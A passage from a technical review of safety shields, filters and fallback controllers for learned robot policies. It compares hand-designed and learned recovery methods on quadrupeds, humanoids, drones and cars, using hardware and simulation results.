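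Model size is another obstacle. Synthesis in the style of Alshiekh and colleagues needs a finite list of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. Nguyen and colleagues note that numerical safety methods have a similar limit of five or six variables. An accurate model of a drone in free flight needs 12 variables, and a model of most legged robots needs 30 to 50. With only ten values per variable, the drone model would have a trillion states.

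The closest hardware test is the one Evans and colleagues ran on a model car. Its rule, "always stay on the track", is one of the simplest that temporal logic can express. If the car's motion were fully predictable, a synthesis program given this rule would build essentially the same table of safe states as theirs.

A synthesised shield would replace an unsafe command with a steering angle it had already verified as safe. The car's pure pursuit controller did not guarantee that its angle was verified, but Evans and colleagues could have provided this guarantee by storing which of the nine angles were safe in each state.

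Temporal logic would be more useful for rules about order and timing, such as the minimum time between valve changes in the water-tank example. Yang and colleagues' A1 quadruped also followed a timing rule, but the researchers directly set each recovery to last one second.

Shirwatkar and colleagues cite a related method by Gu and colleagues for two-legged robots. It uses signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for continuous measurements, to guide model predictive control (MPC). It therefore plans the robot's movements rather than shielding a learned policy.

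### A fixed stance and a learned fallback under the same rope

The table counts hand-made parts but does not show how much each one contributed. In a 2024 preprint, Nguyen and colleagues compared contributions more directly with a pull test on the S40 quadruped. They tested the robot with only the learned network, with only a simple controller that holds it in a fixed stance, and with the complete fallback that combines the two.

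An operator pulled the robot from the left and right, with the rope at a low angle (about −6° to 23°) or a high one (about 29° to 57°). All forces are in newtons and come from tests on the physical robot. A ≥ marks a lower bound, where the robot withstood the pull and the operator could not pull harder in ten attempts.

| Controller | Left, low | Left, high | Right, low | Right, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
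| Fixed stance, hand-designed | ≥ 151.9 | ≥ 173.7 | ≥ 140.3 | ≥ 142.6 |
| Learned network | ≥ 100.5 | ≥ 150.3 | ≥ 121.6 | ≥ 121.9 |
| Complete fallback | ≥ 87.1 | ≥ 61.1 | ≥ 99.3 | ≥ 59.1 |
| Network trained with random pushes | 46.4 | 43 | 57.2 | ≥ 72.1 |
| Hand-written walking gait | 83.2 | 96.9 | ≥ 82.8 | 59 |

The fixed stance has the highest figures, but the first three rows give only lower bounds, so they do not show which of those controllers is strongest. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the robot could move towards the pull, which kept the operator from pulling harder. A low figure may therefore mean that the robot gave way sensibly rather than that it was close to falling. This could explain why the complete fallback has lower figures than either of its parts.

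The preprint's text claims more than these measurements support. It says the learned network withstood more than about 150 N from all directions, but only one of the four figures reaches 150 N. It also says the complete fallback outperformed the walking gait, but with a high pull from the left, the gait withstood 96.9 N, while the fallback is known to withstand only 61.1 N.

The test supports two other conclusions. The network trained against an adversary withstood much stronger pulls than the one trained with random pushes, at least in the three directions where the second network's limit is known. The stable stance also seems to have mattered in training. A network trained only to avoid falls, with no stance to aim for, overreacted and flipped the robot before anyone pulled the rope. But two networks trained with ordinary rewards failed in the same way even though they were rewarded for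 reaching the stance, so defining a stance was not enough by itself.

The comparison also favours the fixed stance, which only has to hold a robot that is already standing. It does not show whether the stance could keep a robot from falling mid-stride, as the learned network is meant to do. *MAGICS* reports a later test in which a Unitree Go2 with a learned safety policy withstood pulls peaking above 120 N over 25 seconds. The robot and the test were different, so this figure cannot be compared directly with those for the S40.

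### What to do when the optimiser has no answer

A filter that only corrects commands needs a fallback for when no command satisfies every limit. Muraccioli and colleagues compared two fallbacks for the H1 humanoid, in simulation only, on uneven ground made of randomly rotated boxes. The quadratic program (QP) had no solution in about 5% of cases with the torque version and about 11% with the acceleration version. The QP always had a solution in their other experiments, so the hardware runs did not test either fallback.

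The first plan, damping, makes each joint resist its own motion:

torque = −k_d × joint speed

If k_d is 5 Nm per rad/s, a joint turning at 2 rad/s receives 10 Nm of torque against its motion, but a stationary joint receives none. Damping can therefore slow a collapse but cannot hold the robot up. The second plan, rollback, returns control to the unfiltered policy and clips its torques at the motor limits. The robot can still act to balance itself but may exceed its other limits.

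The choice made no significant difference to how long the robot survived. It typically survived 10 to 11 seconds, and the median difference between paired trials was below 0.35 seconds (all p > 0.08). The only trials to reach the 60-second cutoff used the rollback plan.

Muraccioli and colleagues do not specify whether the 5% and 11% are shares of trials or of control steps, and this affects how much the result means. If 5% refers to trials, only about ten of the 200 trials for that version used the fallback, and even doubling the survival time in those ten would hardly change the overall median. If it refers to control steps, the fallback may have acted in most trials, and the similar survival times would be better evidence that the choice matters little.

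Muraccioli and colleagues suggest a future quadratic program (QP) that prioritizes position and collision limits over torque and speed limits. Wang and colleagues put torque limits in the top priority level for their hexapod. In both designs, an engineer decides which limit the robot may break first, and the filter's guarantee does not hold when limits conflict.

### The case for a fallback that engineers can check

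Some researchers argue for assuring safety with a simple fallback that engineers can analyse. Thumm and Althoff only have to verify that the arm can stop in time, whatever the policy has learned, because a stopped arm cannot strike anyone. Mao and colleagues similarly use their physics-based teacher only for safety and leave performance to the learned student.

Yang and colleagues' results on the physical A1 support this view. Their MPC fallback worked better than their neural network, but they give no figures for the difference.

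Most of the hand-designed fallbacks in the table, however, lack complete assurance on the robot. Of the eight studies that used only a hand-designed fallback, just one, the braking arm, has a guarantee with no known gap beyond its stated assumptions about people, sensors and brakes. The other seven fall short in different ways:

- The F1TENTH supervisor did not verify its replacement steering angles.
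- The filters on the Crazyflie and the 1:28-scale car could break their softened limits.
- The published settings for Mao and colleagues' A1 do not meet all the conditions of their proof.
- The fallbacks on Yang and colleagues' A1, Hildisch and colleagues' car and the competition arms had no proof covering the hardware.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their recovery controller can still fail to save the robot, which they attribute to flaws in both the controller and the trigger that activates it. They based the trigger on the capture point, the place where a robot would have to step to come to rest. The first thresholds kept this point within 10 cm on the A1, but the group had to adjust them on the robot.

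A verified stop is also no help to a drone in flight or a quadruped in mid-stride.

### The case against relying on one

Nguyen and colleagues argue that analytical methods depend on hand design and simplified models, which restrict a legged robot to conditions such as a predefined stable gait. In their hardware trials, a fallback trained on flat ground prevented every fall over foam mounds. But learned fallbacks also fail in unfamiliar conditions. The Go1 using He and colleagues' learned recovery policy collided in eight of ten runs on an oiled floor.

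Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulation, where their recovery policy was a neural network. The robot fell in 2.46% of training runs while learning the catwalk but in 9.50% while learning to pace. They attribute the higher rate to the sudden switch from pacing to the recovery policy's different gait, which made the robot wobble.

Shirwatkar and colleagues argue that standard recovery controllers ignore the task and are too cautious, but they did not test this claim directly. They compared their filter with the unfiltered plan and with two other filters that used a simplified model of the robot, but not with a recovery controller.

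Mao and colleagues provide some evidence from simulation that their hand-designed teacher was cautious. It was slower alone than when it shared control with the learned student, and it used more energy (26.8 kJ compared with 21.7 kJ). Average power was almost the same, so the shared controller used less energy because it finished sooner. But a fallback normally acts only part of the time, and how often it acts depends on the trigger.

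A hand-made safety layer can intervene less often than a learned one. On the physical A1, the recovery policy controlled the robot for far more steps under Recovery RL's learned risk estimate than under the hand-set thresholds of Yang and colleagues.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating the fallback as a single component. It includes a rule for when to take over, a way of moving the robot and a set of states that count as safe to end in. Designers can train some of these parts and make others by hand. The gameplay filter uses a simulation to determine when to intervene and a learned network to move the robot, but engineers defined the final stance.

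*Winning a Won Game* addresses which end state a safety filter should require. A filter that only requires a quadruped to reach the far side of a gap safely may allow a jump that ends in a fall on landing. The proposed filter also requires the robot to remain safe afterwards. In tests on a Unitree Go2 with a 25 cm gap, in hardware and in simulation, the paper reports a significantly higher success rate than with two comparison filters. Engineers still defined safety by hand, in terms of the trunk's clearance and tilt and the force of contact on any part other than the feet.

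A fair hardware test of the two kinds of fallback would keep the trigger and the safe end states the same and change only the recovery controller.
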